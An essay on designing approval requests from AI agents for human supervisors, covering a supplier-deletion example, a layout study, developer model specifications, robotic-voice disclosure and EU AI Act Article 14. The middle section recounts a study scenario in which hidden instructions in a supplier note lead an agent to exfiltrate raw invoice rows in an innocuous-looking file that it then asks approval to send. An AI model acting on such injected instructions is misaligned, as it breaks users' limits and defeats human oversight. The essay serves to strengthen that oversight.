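> Hi! I've been through the supplier list, as you asked, and found 412 suppliers we haven't paid since 2019. I'd like to delete their records, along with the 6,180 invoices attached to them. I checked the payments ledger, so I'm fairly confident they're inactive. Nine of them still owe us £2,340 between them on old credit notes, but that's probably not worth chasing. You'd have 30 days to restore anything. Shall I go ahead?

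In fixed fields, the request would look like this:

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | DELETE supplier records and attached invoices | What will happen if I approve? |
| Scope | 412 suppliers, 6,180 invoices | How much will it affect? |
| Reversible | YES for 30 days, then NO | Can we undo a mistake? |
| Evidence | Payments ledger: no payments since 2019 | What did the system check? |
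| Unusual | 9 suppliers owe us £2,340 on credit notes | Which records don't fit the pattern? |

Both versions of the request are flawed because the system checked payments but proposes to delete invoices. If the company has been disputing a supplier's bill since 2023, that supplier will have no recent payments but will have an invoice the company still needs. The clerk can probably notice this mismatch more easily in the table, where the evidence is close to the proposed action. In the message, the clerk reads the conclusion, "so I'm fairly confident they're inactive," before having a chance to question it.

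The table leaves out some useful things, though. It drops the words "as you asked" and so no longer reminds the clerk what they wanted. If the clerk only wanted old suppliers to stop appearing in searches, hiding them would have been enough. The table also omits the system's judgment that £2,340 isn't worth chasing. That judgment may be wrong, but the clerk should know that the system acted on it. Two more fields would fix this, one quoting the clerk's request and one giving the system's reasons in ordinary sentences.

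A conversation also lets the clerk reply, "Delete the others, but keep those nine," which a form with only "approve" and "reject" doesn't allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach, so that an agent doesn't try another way to reach the same goal. For this request, the clerk might need one button that approves everything except the unusual records and another that rules out deletion altogether.

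The fields are only as reliable as whatever fills them in. Ordinary software can count the records that a command would delete and look up how long the backups are kept, but deciding what is unusual is harder. If the language model decides, "NONE" reflects the same judgement that the clerk is supposed to be checking. It would be safer for software to run a fixed set of checks and list them, so the clerk knows that "NONE" means no unpaid balance, no open dispute and no current contract, and that nothing else was checked.

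### Does a better layout prevent bad approvals?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests approval requests much like this one. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

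Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. They used one of four layouts. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence of approving.

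| | Short description | Exact details | Instructions and full log | Same facts, organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved harmful requests | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Approved legitimate requests | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Answered comprehension questions correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Between the first layout and the third, approvals of harmful requests fell by 22.5 percentage points. Organising the same facts better was associated with a further drop of about 8 points, but that estimate is uncertain, with a range from a drop of nearly 20 points to a rise of nearly 4. Designers should therefore focus first on whether the request contains the right facts.

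The best layout quoted the user's restriction word for word, listed the exact file and recipient, and added a sentence explaining the consequence, which was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It left the verdict to the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues intend software to build the explanatory sentence from a record of the agent's actions, without relying on the agent's own account. For the supplier list, the equivalent might be "This will permanently delete the records of nine suppliers who owe the company money."

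Even with this layout, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. The layout was no better than the log when the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps; they approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. The volunteers also had an easier job than most supervisors, because half of their requests were harmful, whereas a supervisor who sees one bad request a month will have got used to approving.

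### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, comes close to treating supervised work as different from conversation. Before an agent acts, it has to agree with the user on what it may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The document recommends recording this scope in set fields, such as permitted tools and maximum cost, with a free-text field for anything else. It also warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything.

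Those fields exist mainly so that software can enforce and audit the limits, but when the model in the examples asks a person for approval, it again writes conversationally. In one example, a user wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The model offers to show the user a list first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, then asks, "Sound good, or do you want me to handle anything differently?"

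The model in that example still makes an excellent choice by archiving the emails. A mistake is then easy to undo, which helps the user more than better wording would. The clerk's agent could do the same by marking the 412 suppliers as inactive.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that explicit rules and defaults make a model's behaviour more predictable. A model should depart from its standards of truthfulness and objectivity only when someone explicitly tells it to, but it may adapt its tone to the conversation without being told to. That flexibility in tone suits a chat better than an approval request, where the wording should change only if the facts have changed.

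Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that rules are more predictable and transparent than judgement, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder for a manipulative user to talk Claude into misbehaving. But it also says that rules can't anticipate every situation and that following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore mostly tries to give Claude good values and judgement, and keeps firm rules for some cases, such as when errors would be severe enough to make predictability critical. By that reasoning, a request for approval to delete something permanently is a good candidate for a fixed format, though the constitution doesn't draw that conclusion. It does ask Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile.

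Both companies thus set supervised work apart mainly by what the model should do, and much less by how its request for approval should read. They may expect product designers to handle the layout, since OpenAI says its document describes the model and not the whole product. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in the agents' usability, transparency and user control.

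OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the default manner as warm, empathetic and helpful. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT users can pick a different base style and adjust its warmth and use of emojis. A clerk could turn down the warmth and emojis, but these settings don't guarantee that the discrepancy will always appear in the same place.

The default style also keeps changing. Between January and May 2026, OpenAI announced five changes to the tone or style of its everyday ChatGPT models. One made the model more conversational, the next made it more measured, and a later one made it more natural, with fewer bullet points. Each change may have helped people chatting, but a company that wants a stable format has to define its own template and check that each new model still fills it in correctly.

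### Should AI voices sound robotic?

*Should AI systems behave like people?* is a 2024 survey of the British public by the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Most respondents thought an AI system should make clear that it isn't human, but many were happy for it to talk in a humanlike way. A majority didn't want it to express emotions, except in stock phrases such as "I'm happy to help". Respondents were most uncomfortable with the idea of personal relationships with AI systems. The survey measured what the public finds acceptable, which may differ from what helps someone find a mistake.

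Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, proposed a way to meet the demand for disclosure in speech. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), they argued that companies should pass every AI voice through a *ring modulator*, the device that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices. It multiplies the sound by a steady low tone. If the voice contains a frequency $f$ and the tone has frequency $m$, the result is

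$$\sin(2\pi f t)\,\sin(2\pi m t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(2\pi (f-m)t) - \cos(2\pi (f+m)t)\right]$$

A 50-hertz tone turns a 200-hertz part of the voice into a pair of frequencies at 150 and 250 hertz. Doing this to every frequency in the voice produces a metallic buzz. Schneier and Raghavan suggested a standard tone of 30 to 80 hertz. The effect takes little computing power, works in real time and leaves the words intelligible, and people already associate it with robots.

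The proposed buzz in synthetic voices would let listeners know what they are talking to without an announcement they might miss. It would be most useful where someone listens to people and machines at once, as pilots do when a cockpit warning interrupts the radio. But a fraudster who clones a voice won't add the buzz, and once listeners expect it, a fake voice without it may sound more convincing than before. The buzz could also make speech harder to follow for people with hearing loss. People who have lost their voice and speak through a synthetic one would have good reason to object if they had to use it.

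The bigger limitation for a supervisor is that the buzz sounds the same whether the system is right or wrong, so it identifies the speaker but doesn't help anyone decide which statements to check. It also wouldn't give a voice the speed and regularity that expert screen-reader users look for.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of *high-risk* systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants or banks decide who gets credit. Developers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to

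- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The first of these depends mainly on the system behaving predictably, and the third on its output having a predictable meaning. The article doesn't require a plain or machine-like style, so a chatty system could comply if its supervisors could still interpret and override its output.

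The requirement about automation bias is the weakest as written, because awareness of a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. A company might try to meet the requirement with an on-screen reminder that AI can make mistakes. Measuring what reviewers miss would be a better check. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend controlled studies with planted errors, which is essentially what Biro and colleagues did. A hospital could do the same with its own doctors, as long as its software stopped the faulty replies from reaching patients.

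An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, gives companies longer to prepare for the Act's duties on high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The clerk's invoice checker is probably not high-risk. A tool that drafts medical advice might be, depending on whether the law treats it as a medical device.

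### Letting people choose

A structured table may suit new clerks as well as experienced ones, even though newcomers to screen readers want different voices from practised users. Khoobi and colleagues' novices gained the most from the structured forms, and with a form they spent more of their time looking at the X-ray than at the report. They already knew the medical terms, so the form reminded them what to look for. A clerk who doesn't know what a credit note is would need an explanation as well.

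Separate novice and expert modes also create a risk of mode confusion, a long-standing problem in aircraft cockpits. If "HOLD" means "wait for the supplier" in the novice view and "do not pay" in the expert view, a clerk who switches between them, or covers for a colleague on holiday, may misread it. Keeping the fields and their meanings the same for everyone, and letting each clerk choose how much explanation appears beneath them, would be safer. New clerks could start with the explanations open and close them once they are no longer needed.

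There is also a case against letting supervisors choose everything. Useful warnings can be unpopular, as "I'm not sure" was in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A busy clerk might switch off the "Unusual" field if given the option. Clerks can reasonably choose the tone and the amount of detail, but whoever is responsible for the payments should decide which facts must appear.

For some work, a humanlike manner is part of what the supervisor has to approve. A reply to a frightened patient should sound kind, and a letter asking a supplier to settle a debt has to be persuasive. The supervisor needs to see the exact words the recipient will read, because no one could judge from a table how the recipient will take the message.

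But a message that would reassure a worried parent may also reassure the doctor who is checking it. Beside the warm draft, the doctor could see a short set of fields that the patient never receives. For the sick child, these might list the symptoms in the parent's message, the urgent causes the system considered, and the advice about when to seek help. If the field for urgent causes read "NONE", the doctor would have a visible reason to stop, which the paragraph about stomach viruses didn't provide. Nobody in these studies tested such a display, and a wrong entry could mislead the doctor just as the draft did. Software could at least copy the symptoms directly from the parent's message, so that the doctor would see them before reading the AI system's explanation.
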